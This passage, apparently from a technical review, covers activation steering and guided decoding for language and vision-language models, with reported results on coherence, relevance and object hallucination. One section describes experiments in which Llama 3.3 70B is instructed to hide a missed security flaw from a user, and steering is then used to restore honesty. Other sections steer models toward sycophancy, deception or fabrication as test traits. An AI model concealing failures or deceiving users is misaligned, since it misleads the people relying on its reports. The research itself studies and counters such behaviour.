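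*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this with ten concepts from AxBench. The researchers built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from that concept's own average. With the skewed set, the vector pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and the combined score for concept, instruction and fluency fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic component caused the drop.

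The proposed remedy, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), needs no topic labels. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. The resulting vector had a similarity of only 0.071 to the topic and kept 88% of its score under the skewed set.

Even a clean vector can interfere with content, because it is added to the same residual stream that carries all the model's information about the prompt. Izawa and colleagues note that the stream also carries knowledge, places, times and whether a statement is true, and they suspect that pushing on it amplifies noise unrelated to the trait. Rescaling is another likely cause, since each layer brings the stream's list of numbers to a standard length before using it. If the list has length 10 and the vector adds 10 at right angles to it, the total length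 is about 14, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of the size it would have had without the vector. A push of 30 shrinks it to 32%. At the extreme, the prompt stops mattering, which is the limit Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe.

### Relevance across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured relevance directly. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, using 200 examples for each vector and coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours covered personality traits, misaligned conduct such as sycophancy and deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and points of style such as capital letters. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question, in separate requests. For comparison, Bas and Novak prompted the same Llama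 model and a larger GPT-4 model to play each role.

Mean relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Mean coherence was 49.3, against about 88.

Bas and Novak describe these figures as averages across all trials and do not say which coefficients they include. Relevance and coherence both fell steadily as the coefficient rose and were close to zero at 20. If the averages cover the whole range from 1 to 20, they mix useful settings with unusable ones, and the 44.0 does not measure the loss from steering at a sensible strength.

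The CCS experiments support this reading. In them, a plain mean-difference vector, also applied at layer 15 of the same model, raised the emotional intensity of short texts from 16.5 to 58.6 out of 100 at strengths where fluency and adherence to the prompt both stayed at 85 or above. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the judge and the writing tasks were different, but they show that a large gain in an attribute need not halve relevance.

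A smaller flaw is that the relevance mark penalises made-up facts. Hallucination is one of the 50 behaviours, so successfully steering a model to hallucinate lowers its relevance mark.

Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. How well steering compared with prompting depended on the kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting Llama |
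|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned conduct | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Points of style varied. Steering produced double spacing reliably, but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. This is plausible and fits the bottom two rows, but they tried only one layer and did not test the mechanism. The table also doesn't fit well with their own coefficient sweep, in which stock characters and points of style peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower. The ranking may therefore depend on which coefficients went into each average.

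They also looked for a way to predict which vectors would work. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict success, with a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. Using more examples helped. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger sets could be applied at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. This fits the planted-topic experiment, since averaging over more texts cancels accidental differences, although it can't cancel a topic that most of the examples share.

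### Inducing a trait and suppressing one

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six traits: malice, sycophancy, fabrication, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser" persona. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, which in this study includes being clear, not confused and free of made-up facts.

Strong steering lowered coherence whether it induced or suppressed a trait, but with induction the fall began at smaller coefficients and was steeper. This held for all six traits in both models. Izawa and colleagues propose that this is because suppression moves a model toward the neutral answers it usually gives, while induction moves it toward text it rarely writes. For fabrication, part of the fall comes from the scoring, because successful steering makes the model invent facts, and invented facts lower the coherence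 score.

Much of the damage did not show up in standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Choosing an answer takes very little writing, so errors have little chance to build up, and a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model still writes sensible answers. On Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell more in one than the other. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly, but only at larger coefficients than those at which coherence collapsed.

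To limit the damage, Izawa and colleagues looked for where the trait enters the residual stream. They computed a vector at every layer. Its direction changed sharply after one attention step, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, the same three heads contributed most to the vector for all six traits. In Qwen, setting the output of the high-scoring heads to zero sharply reduced the traits when the instructions asked for them, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect.

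They then steered only the output of those three heads and compared this with pushing elsewhere. The score is the average level of control attainable while coherence stays at 80 or higher, and higher is better for suppression too. These three cases show how much the location can matter:

| Where the vector enters | Inducing humour, Qwen | Inducing fabrication, Llama | Suppressing humour, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
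| Residual stream after the feed-forward step | 17.8 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 | 100.0 |

Across six traits, each induced and suppressed, steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were inducing malice, sycophancy and fabrication, where steering the residual stream after attention scored higher. For inducing these traits, steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. Izawa and colleagues take this smaller drop as a sign that harmful responses involve more than style.

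The gains may be harder to repeat in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, the team found such heads in several layers instead of one. The coherence score is also only indirect evidence of whether the answers fit their questions.

### Pushing only some of the tokens

Steering every token by the same amount also moves tokens that already have the attribute. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues avoid this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) by measuring where each token lies along the steering direction. The direction comes from a simple classifier trained on the two sets of responses, but closely matches the mean difference.

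They compare a uniform push with two conditional rules that leave a token unchanged if it is already on the wanted side of a boundary. *Steer-to-Target-Projection* moves every other token to a fixed position typical of text with the attribute. *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* reflects it across the boundary, so a token close to the boundary moves only slightly.

Suppose honest text averages 4 along the direction, dishonest text averages −4, and the boundary is at 0. A uniform push equal to the gap between the averages adds 8 to everything. The rules then move three tokens as follows:

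| Original position | Uniform push | Fixed target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

All three repair the clearly dishonest token. The uniform push also sends the honest one far beyond the range of ordinary honest text.

In the main tests, Llama 3.3 70B received malicious instructions, and steering had to undo their effect. Some instructions were to hide a failure, such as a security flaw the model had missed in a code review. Others made it dismissive toward people in distress. At the best layers, the three methods brought honesty to 62–77 out of 100, with coherence of 87–89, and compassion to 71–78, with coherence of 87–95. Coherence was similar partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with good instructions, then picked those that gave the most honesty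 or compassion.

The methods differed more on general tasks. The uniform push lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, at the chosen settings, and the scores collapsed at higher coefficients. The mirror rule preserved scores best. The fixed target did well when steering toward compassion, but it reduced Llama's general ability when steering toward honesty, because ordinary text there lies near or below the honesty boundary and is treated as dishonest. The mirror rule works better on such text because it moves it less. In the worked example, it moves the token at −1 by two units, while the fixed target moves it by five. With Qwen3.6 27B, the fixed target caused no such loss.

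AlpacaEval comes closest to measuring content fidelity here, because a judge compares answers to ordinary instructions and an answer on the wrong subject should lose. The honesty score also measures content, because each scenario includes a record of what the model must disclose, and leaving it out counts as dishonest. Steering toward honesty therefore restores content that the malicious instructions had suppressed, so it is an easier case than steering toward an attribute that competes with the subject.

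Damage can also accumulate over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran five-turn dialogues for honesty and ten-turn dialogues for compassion. The uniform push produced the most repetition in both sets, and its coherence declined in the compassion dialogues but not in the honesty ones. The mirror rule produced the least repetition of the three methods.

The CCS study went further, with 20 turns on Qwen3 8B and five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations. It counted replies that contained the concept and were at least passably fluent. With a plain mean-difference vector, the share of such replies fell from 36% to 10%, mainly because the model got stuck in repetition. With CCS, it fell from 93% to 80%. With a written instruction to include the concept, it fell from 91% to 71% because the concept faded from the replies, while fluency did not decline. The study did not rate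 relevance after the first turn, so a fluent reply about islands counted as a success even if it did not answer the user's question.

### Counting only results that keep to the task

Comparing methods by their highest attribute scores can favor a method that steers so strongly that its text is no longer fluent or no longer follows the prompt. For emotions and personality traits, the CCS study prevents this with a quality gate. The researchers try eleven steering strengths for each target, discard those at which average fluency or average adherence to the prompt falls below 85 out of 100, and report the best attribute score among the rest.

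The emotion prompts ask for simple pieces, such as a story about someone sorting laundry. The judge is instructed not to treat strong emotion in itself as a departure from the task, so an angry story about laundry can still get full marks for adherence. This sensibly keeps the attribute from counting as a loss of content. However, the judge gives all three marks for these tests in a single response, so one may influence another.

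The researchers then repeated the selection with other thresholds. The figures below are percentage increases in the attribute score over unsteered text, averaged across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Linear-AcT, the third method, adjusts activations at several layers to match their distribution in texts with the attribute.

| Attribute and method | Gate 50 | Gate 70 | Gate 85 | Gate 90 |
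|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, mean difference | +291% | +281% | +236% | +180% |
| Emotions, CCS | +349% | +343% | +321% | +276% |
| Emotions, Linear-AcT | +161% | +161% | +161% | +158% |
| Personality, mean difference | +24% | +22% | +18% | +18% |
| Personality, CCS | +37% | +34% | +29% | +17% |
| Personality, Linear-AcT | +26% | +25% | +24% | +25% |

The gate has little effect below 70. On emotions, raising it from 70 to 90 cuts the mean-difference vector's gain by more than a third and CCS's by about a fifth. Linear-AcT loses almost nothing, because its milder steering already kept the output on task. On personality, the best method changes at the strictest gate, partly because of missing data. On Gemma, no Linear-AcT setting passed for one of the five traits, so its average there covers only the other four.

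The gate applies to averages, so individual texts can still score badly. For example, average adherence would be 85 if 15 texts in 100 ignored the task completely and the rest followed it perfectly.

On AxBench, where the attribute is itself a subject, the same kind of gate is much harder to pass. Without a gate, as in the main results, CCS increases the combined score by 404%, compared with 143% for the mean difference. When the gate requires 1.4 out of 2 for both fluency and instruction, 45 of the 50 concepts pass for every method, and the gains on those concepts are 193% and 67%. At 1.6, 11 concepts remain and the gains are 91% and 48%. At 1.7, which is equivalent to 85 out of 100, no concept passes for every method.

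One example shows what the instruction score measures. The prompt asks for a total profit percentage from four quarterly figures, and the steering concept is accountability. Linear-AcT produces fluent remarks about individual responsibility and society that never mention profits, and the judge gives them 2 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The CCS answer stays on the topic of profits but refers to "the accountability of each quarter's actions". It gets 2 for following the instruction, although the phrase makes little sense in a calculation.

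Human ratings from the same study suggest that even the best of these vectors makes responses somewhat less relevant. Twenty-three raters scored 296 responses to AxBench instructions. They rated the CCS response less relevant than the unsteered one for 41% of the instructions, and at least as relevant for the rest. The 41% figure is uncertain because the comparison covers fewer than 60 instructions, most of the responses had only one rater, and the scale had just three points.

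### A sweep over kinds of question

Morise tested how much the safe range of coefficients depends on what the steering is for. Llama 3.1 8B had to write one question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. The prompt did not say what kind of question, and steering had to produce one of seven kinds: about criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives.

The vectors come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Morise's autoencoder has 65,536 features, with 256 active at once. For each kind of question, an algorithm picks features that should bring the overall pattern of activity close to the pattern for sample questions of that kind. It excludes any feature that would move the activity too far from the pattern for all the sample questions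 together.

Raising the coefficient produced more questions of the intended kind, but at high values the questions became less well formed. This decline began at smaller coefficients for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely generates such questions, so producing them requires a larger change from its usual output. Izawa and colleagues give a similar explanation for why inducing a trait does more harm than suppressing it.

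The quality score runs from 0 to 5 and is higher for a single short, natural question with no preface or extra explanation. It does not measure whether the question is on topic, and the prompt for judging the kind of question includes an instruction to ignore topic relevance. A well-formed request for evidence about gun laws would therefore count as a success even if the topic was compulsory voting.

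Morise reports the best share of correct questions at an average quality of at least 4.5 on Llama, and at least 4.9 in a second experiment on Gemma-2 9B. Five of the seven kinds appear here:

| Kind of question | Llama, steering | Llama, prompting | Gemma, steering at layer 20 | Gemma, steering at layer 31 | Gemma, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 44.0% | 85.5% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
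| Scope | 49.5% | 37.5% | 64.0% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 97.0% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Evidence | 85.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 89.5% | 77.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 91.0% |

On Llama, the best share for questions about causes was about 70% across the sweep, but only 44% at settings that met the quality requirement. Prompting does not always meet the requirement either. On Llama, the prompted questions about evidence and alternatives averaged only 4.08 for quality.

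On Gemma, steering reached at least 95% for causes under a stricter requirement, so the kind of question alone does not explain the problem on Llama. The layer also matters, since steering at layer 31 instead of layer 20 raised the share from 76.0% to 99.5% for evidence and from 64.0% to 92.5% for scope, but slightly lowered it for alternatives.

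## Experiments that guide text with an image

In the experiments so far, the content to preserve was a text prompt, question or source. An image can also serve as the content, the control signal, or both. When a model writes a joke about a photograph, the photograph is the content and humour is the attribute. When it writes a story from a title while a picture influences the plot, the title is the content and the picture is the control signal. In plain captioning the picture is both, so stronger control should bring the text closer to its content instead of displacing it, provided the signal measures what is in the picture.

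### Giving a text-only model an image

GPT-2 and BERT accept only text. Between late 2021 and 2023, three systems used CLIP to steer such models toward text that matched an image, without training them on captioned images. These systems are now obsolete because newer models take images as input, but they show what happens when an image-text score steers a language model.

*ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) adapted PPLM to caption images. GPT-2 starts from the words "Image of a". For each of the 512 most likely next tokens, the program adds the token to the caption so far and has CLIP compare the result with the image. It divides the similarities by 0.01 and applies a softmax to get target probabilities, so a candidate whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's gets about 20 times the target probability. Five PPLM-style gradient steps then move GPT-2's predictions toward the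 target, with a penalty for moving far from the original predictions.

CLIP has to score unfinished captions here, which causes the same problem as scoring an unfinished text for sentiment. For example, GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and the program did not pick "zeb", so its captions described zebras as striped animals. Beam search reduced the problem.

Tewel and colleagues tested ZeroCap on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions. Its average CLIP score was 0.87, against 0.77 or 0.78 for three systems trained on the collection, but its CIDEr score was only 14.6, against 108 to 141. CIDEr favors the trained systems because they had learned the phrasing of the reference captions, and the CLIP score favors ZeroCap because CLIP guided its choice of words. One ZeroCap caption reads "A flight meal being served on the Boeing 707", where the trained systems'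 captions mention a tray of food. "Flight meal" is the better description, but a picture of a meal rarely shows the type of aircraft.

MAGIC, which Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, introduced, needs no gradient steps. It takes the model's k most likely next tokens, gives each candidate v the score

(1 − α) · p(v) − α · r(v) + β · m(v)

and picks the highest. Here p(v) is the language model's probability for v, and r(v) is a penalty for resembling earlier tokens. The image enters through m(v):

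m(v) = e^(CLIP(image, text + v)) / Σ e^(CLIP(image, text + z))

The sum runs over all k candidates z, so the values of m add up to one. β is the control strength, and setting it to zero removes the image's influence.

Suppose the caption so far is "A dog on a". The language model gives "couch" a probability of 0.30 and "skateboard" 0.02, while m is 0.10 for "couch" and 0.40 for "skateboard". With α at 0.1 and no repetition penalty, "couch" scores 0.27 and "skateboard" 0.02 when β is 0. When β is 2, "couch" scores 0.47 and "skateboard" 0.82. Weighted decoding normally adds log probabilities, which give an improbable word a very low score. MAGIC adds the probabilities themselves, so at β = 2 a high enough image score can outweigh any difference in the language model's probabilities. Fluency then depends mostly on the shortlist, which had 45 candidates in the MS-COCO test.

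Su and colleagues first trained GPT-2 for under two hours on the text of captions, without images, so the model was frozen only while it wrote. On MS-COCO, their method, MAGIC, had a CIDEr score of 7.7 with β, the weight on the image term, set to 0, and 49.3 with β set to 2. Only the image term differed between the two runs, and CIDEr compares the output with human captions and doesn't use CLIP, so this is good evidence that the steering added real content. ZeroCap reached 34.5 with the same trained GPT-2, more than twice its original score, which suggests that much of its earlier shortfall came from phrasing. MAGIC was also about 27 times faster than ZeroCap.

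In another experiment, the control signal was a picture and the content was a story title. For each title, the program found the closest match among 3.3 million web pictures, then wrote a story with β set to 0.15. Five graders rated stories for 200 titles on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the picture to the decoding rule raised the score for fit with the title from 2.86 to 3.20 and the score for relevance to the picture from 2.07 to 2.40. For the title "Sand Volleyball", the story written without a picture describes a rainy trip to a park, while the one written with a picture describes a two-hour game on a beach.

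Because the program had picked a picture to match the title, control improved content fidelity here, much as a relevance classifier would in the footbridge example. A picture that clashed with the title would be a harder test. A later system, ZeroGen, steers with an image and control words together.

### Adding a style to the caption

A humorous or gloomy caption has to satisfy two signals, one for the image and one for the style. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ConZIC*, combined them in a system that can revise its earlier words. It starts with a row of blanks, usually twelve, and visits the positions in random order. At each one it blanks out the current word and has BERT propose 200 words that fit the text on both sides. It then keeps the word with the highest value of

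0.02 · fluency + 2 · image match + 5 · style

The terms are probabilities from BERT, CLIP and a style classifier, in that order. The last term is used only for style control. For a twelve-word caption, the system compares 36,000 candidate sentences with the image over 15 rounds, but it is still about five times faster than ZeroCap.

The table shows how often the captions had the target attribute and how closely they matched the image, as measured by CLIP. CLIP scores can exceed 1 because the measure scales up the raw similarities.

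| Control | Photographs | Accuracy | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | MS-COCO | – | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| positive | SentiCap | 97.2% | 0.99 |
| negative | SentiCap | 99.1% | 0.97 |
| romantic | FlickrStyle10k | 96.3% | 1.02 |
| humorous | FlickrStyle10k | 91.4% | 1.02 |
| fixed sentence pattern | MS-COCO | 15.5% → 83.4% | 1.01 → 0.96 |

Style control appears to barely reduce relevance to the image, but the style rows and the uncontrolled row use different sets of photographs, so the differences between them could come from the photographs themselves. Only the last row gives a comparison on the same images. Its control was a required sequence of parts of speech, with a noun in one place and a verb in another. The CLIP score fell by 0.05 and CIDEr fell from 12.8 to 10.9. Zeng and colleagues attribute these drops to photographs that do not suit the pattern.

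Another experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the CLIP scores. Zeng and colleagues deleted words from human captions and had ConZIC fill the gaps. The average CLIP score was 0.83 with a quarter of the words replaced, 0.89 with half and 0.93 with three quarters, while BLEU fell from 61 to 8. It is much more likely that the score is biased towards words that CLIP itself selected than that ConZIC describes photographs better than people do. If so, a styled caption could lose some accuracy and keep a high score.

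The sample captions suggest that steering can make a caption inaccurate even when it names the right objects. For one photograph of an elephant and a white bird, a positive caption describes a duck enjoying a chat with the elephant, and a negative one describes a scared bird fearing that the vicious elephant will eat it. Both mention the two animals, so CLIP can still match them to the picture, but the feelings come from the style classifier. This is harmless in a joke, but someone relying on the negative caption would be wrongly told that the elephant is vicious.

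### Counting invented objects

Newer models take the image as part of their input. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that most of the following experiments use, passes the image through CLIP's image encoder and converts the result into 576 tokens, which the language model processes along with the prompt. The model can still follow patterns it learned from text over what the image shows. For example, it may mention a bookshelf that isn't in a picture of a living room, because living rooms often have one. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and several recent methods try to reduce them by strengthening the image's influence during generation.

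The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed in two versions:

object-level CHAIR = invented objects / all objects mentioned

caption-level CHAIR = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both measures. In one example, a system described a woman "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph had no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was invented, so its object-level CHAIR is 33%. CIDEr still gave this caption a score of 87, compared with 54 for a correct caption that left out the bench. The same problem appeared more generally when Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of one captioning system. The version trained to maximise CIDEr scored higher on it, at 117 against 108, but put invented objects in 13.6% of its captions,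 compared with 8.4% for the other version.

CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in MS-COCO. A list of synonyms maps other words to these kinds, such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions, because each source alone misses some objects in the image. CHAIR does not check colours, numbers, positions, moods or objects outside the 80 kinds. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an alternative called ALOHa, in which a language model picks out objects of any kind. CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the same two definitions to captions prompted by a request for a detailed description.

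CHAIR ignores omissions. Most of the recent studies therefore add *object recall*:

recall = objects in the image that the caption mentions / all objects in the image

Some studies instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, which equals one minus object-level CHAIR. A model that names only the most obvious object will have high precision but low recall, and therefore a low F1.

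### Turning up the image's influence

Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, apply the idea of classifier-free guidance inside the network. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, such as LLaVA.) For the token the model is about to write, each layer computes its attention output twice, once normally and once with the image tokens hidden. The difference between the two is the image's contribution, and the method adds more of it:

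output = with image + γ · (with image − without image)

If a number in the output is 3 with the image and 2 without, γ = 2.4 raises it to 5.4.

Hiding the image tokens does not remove the image completely, because the text tokens have already absorbed some of its content in earlier layers. The hidden-image version also attends more to the text, which distorts the comparison. Jo and colleagues therefore remove the part of the difference that points the same way as the text-only output. At an F1 of about 74, object-level CHAIR was 4.8% with this correction and 8.8% without it.

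They then varied γ from 1.0 to 3.0 on LLaVA-1.5, with captions of up to 128 tokens. The recall column below is approximate because it is calculated from the published F1 and object-level CHAIR.

| γ | Invented objects | Captions with an invention | F1 | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.8% | 47.4% | 77.8 | 70% | 91.6 |
| 1.9 | 8.6% | 36.4% | 79.3 | 70% | 83.5 |
| 2.4 | 4.8% | 21.0% | 74.4 | 61% | 72.4 |
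| 2.6 | 4.8% | 15.4% | 68.0 | 53% | 58.7 |
| 2.8 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 60.4 | 44% | 42.0 |
| 3.0 | 4.2% | 6.2% | 51.8 | 35% | 25.8 |

Raising the control strength from 1.0 to 1.9 removes a third of the invented objects without lowering recall, so content fidelity improves however it is defined. From 1.9 to 2.4, the rate of invention falls by nearly half, but the captions also leave out more of what is in the image. Beyond 2.4, object-level CHAIR barely changes while recall drops sharply.

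The share of captions with an invented object keeps falling in that last stretch, but shorter captions alone would produce most of the drop. If each mentioned object has a 4.8% chance of being invented, a caption with five objects has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with two has a 9% chance. Caption-level CHAIR therefore improves when captions get shorter, even if each mentioned object is no more likely to be in the image.

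Jo and colleagues chose γ = 2.4 on the same benchmark they used to report their results, which follows earlier practice but favours the method. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for object-level CHAIR in LLaVA-1.5 without guidance: 18.3% in the main comparison and 12.1% in a test that adds noise to the images. Weak guidance in a few layers gave values of about 12% to 14%, so the lower figure seems the fairer baseline for the sweep. Against that baseline, guidance at γ = 1.0 had no effect, and the method reduced CHAIR from about 12% to 5%.

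As with other methods, a guidance strength that suits one model can fail on another. MiniGPT-4, a different open model from 2023, worked best at γ = 0.3. At 0.4, only 1.6% of the objects it mentioned were invented, but F1 had dropped from about 70 to 54. Between those two settings, its captions grew from 66 words to 95 while mentioning fewer of the objects in the picture, so checking caption length would not have revealed the loss.

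The choice of layers also matters. With γ at 10 in the last eight of LLaVA's 32 layers, captions kept their normal length and F1 was 75.7. With the same value in the first eight layers, captions averaged 1.2 words and F1 was 0.2. Both versions of CHAIR were zero, the best possible score, because the captions had almost no content.

The guided model also said yes less often when asked whether an object was present. On randomly chosen objects, LLaVA-1.5 correctly said yes for 80% of those present, down from 89%, but 96% of its yes answers were right, up from 90%. Overall accuracy fell by about one point on these questions but rose by four points on questions about absent objects that typically accompany the things in the picture, where relying on language patterns causes the most errors.

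A moderate setting did better on two newer models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT. At γ = 2.0, object-level CHAIR fell from about 8% to 5.5% on both, and F1 rose by two to three points. These models invent fewer objects to begin with, and they show the same pattern as the first part of the sweep. Up to a point, putting more weight on the image makes captions more accurate without making them less complete.

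### Selecting for accuracy or completeness

Guidance of this kind has one dial, which moves accuracy and completeness together in ways the user can't separate. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, gave each its own signal. Their program has the model write 30 versions of the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the caption ends. The score is

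w · accuracy + (1 − w) · completeness

A small vision-language model scores accuracy. It was trained on pairs of responses, one with invented content and one without. To measure completeness, an object detector lists the objects in the image, and the program calculates the share of them that the caption mentions. The user sets w between 0 and 1.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 on MS-COCO were:

| Setting | Invented objects | Recall | Words |
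|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 15.1% | 81.3% | 90 |
| w = 1.0 (accuracy only) | 4.5% | 76.0% | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 98 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 105 |
| w = 0 (completeness only) | 24.2% | 85.2% | 109 |

At w = 0.25, the steered model invents objects at half the rate of the unsteered model and has slightly higher recall. This improvement comes from the scoring. It can't come from saying less, because the captions are longer, and generating more candidates doesn't explain it, because 15.7% of objects were still invented when ordinary beam search used 30 beams. The scoring increased the time per caption from 1.4 seconds to about 15.

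After that gain, accuracy and completeness trade off against each other. Moving w from 0.25 to 0 adds less than four points of recall but triples the rate of invention. A signal that rewards only completeness favours sentences that name many plausible things, some of which will be wrong.

Mañas and colleagues also reran CLIP-Guided Decoding, which reduced invented content to 9.5% with recall at 80.1%. This improvement was measured independently of CLIP, but a scorer trained to recognise invented content did considerably better.

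Steering has less room to reduce invented objects in newer models. Without steering, 5.8% of the objects in captions from Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, were invented. Steering with w = 0.5 lowered this to 4.8% at the same recall. But recall was only 71%, ten points below that of the older LLaVA-1.5. Mañas and colleagues suggest that Llama's training made it more conservative. The prompts may also have contributed, since Llama was asked for "a few sentences" and LLaVA for a detailed description. SmolVLM-2, a small model from 2025, was also asked for a detailed description, and its recall was still only 70%. Part of the improvement in CHAIR between generations of models may therefore come from captions that mention fewer objects.

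A photograph of an otter beside two frisbees shows differences that the numbers don't capture. Without steering, LLaVA called the animal a brown bear. Steered for accuracy only, it described a black otter and "two circular objects", one yellow and one pink. Steered for completeness only, it named the otter and the frisbees but added a small boat that wasn't there. Theph​rase "circular objects" is true because it is vague, and CHAIR doesn't count it because it is not on the list of 80 objects. The list includes bears but not beavers, so CHAIR would count "brown bear" as an error but not "possibly a beaver", which LLaVA wrote at w = 0.5.

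### Becoming more accurate by saying less

In the strictest case, a system improves a caption only by deleting from it. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) ran LLaVA-1.5 with and without the image and trained a classifier on the difference in internal activations between the two runs. The classifier labels each token accurate or inaccurate. Once the model has written its caption, the system removes every sentence whose share of tokens labeled accurate is below a threshold.

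| Threshold | Invented objects | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 13.6% | 79.5% | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 73.8% | 76.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.6% | 70.6% | 70.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.1% | 66.3% | 62.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 61.1% | 54.5 |

The filtered captions add nothing to the unfiltered ones, so the whole gain comes from deletion. In a variant, the program chose the best of three candidates for each sentence. At a threshold of 0.8, this left the rate of invention at 5.3% and raised recall only to 63.7%, perhaps because the candidates were too similar.

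Deletion works because errors cluster toward the end of a caption, as Sun and colleagues found in 16,000 captions in which people had marked the inaccurate parts. A description tends to start with what is most prominent. LLaVA then often continues with a stock phrase such as "In addition to", which must be followed by another object whether or not the picture contains one. In an example caption, removing the image hardly changed many of the later token probabilities. When asked directly whether the objects in its own captions were present, LLaVA answered no for about 10% of them, and those answers were usually right, so the model had access to information that had not determined what it wrote.

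Suppose the first two sentences of a caption name four objects that are all in the picture, and the last sentence names one that is and one that is not. The caption's invention rate is one in six. Cutting the last sentence removes a true statement along with the false one and lowers the rate to zero, although the model is no better at identifying what is in the picture.

The same calculation allows a rough comparison of the three studies. For every 100 objects in the images, recall gives the number that the captions mention correctly, and combining recall with object-level CHAIR gives the number of objects mentioned that are not in the images. The figures below are estimates from the published scores. They ignore repeated mentions, and the studies used different samples of MS-COCO.

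| Change in steering | Correctly mentioned | Invented | Correct objects lost per invention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: none → 0.5 | 79.5 → 73.8 | 12.5 → 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Filter: none → 0.8 | 79.5 → 61.1 | 12.5 → 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Guidance: γ 1.0 → 2.4 | 70.2 → 61.1 | 10.3 → 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Guidance: γ 2.4 → 3.0 | 61.1 → 35.5 | 3.1 → 1.6 | 17 |
| Reward: none → w = 1.0 | 81.3 → 76.0 | 14.4 → 3.6 | 0.5 |
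| Reward: none → w = 0.25 | 81.3 → 81.6 | 14.4 → 6.8 | none |

Within each method, stronger steering loses more correct objects for each invented object it removes, but the differences between methods are even larger. The strongest guidance loses 17 correct objects for each additional invented object it removes, while reward-guided decoding at w = 0.25 loses none.

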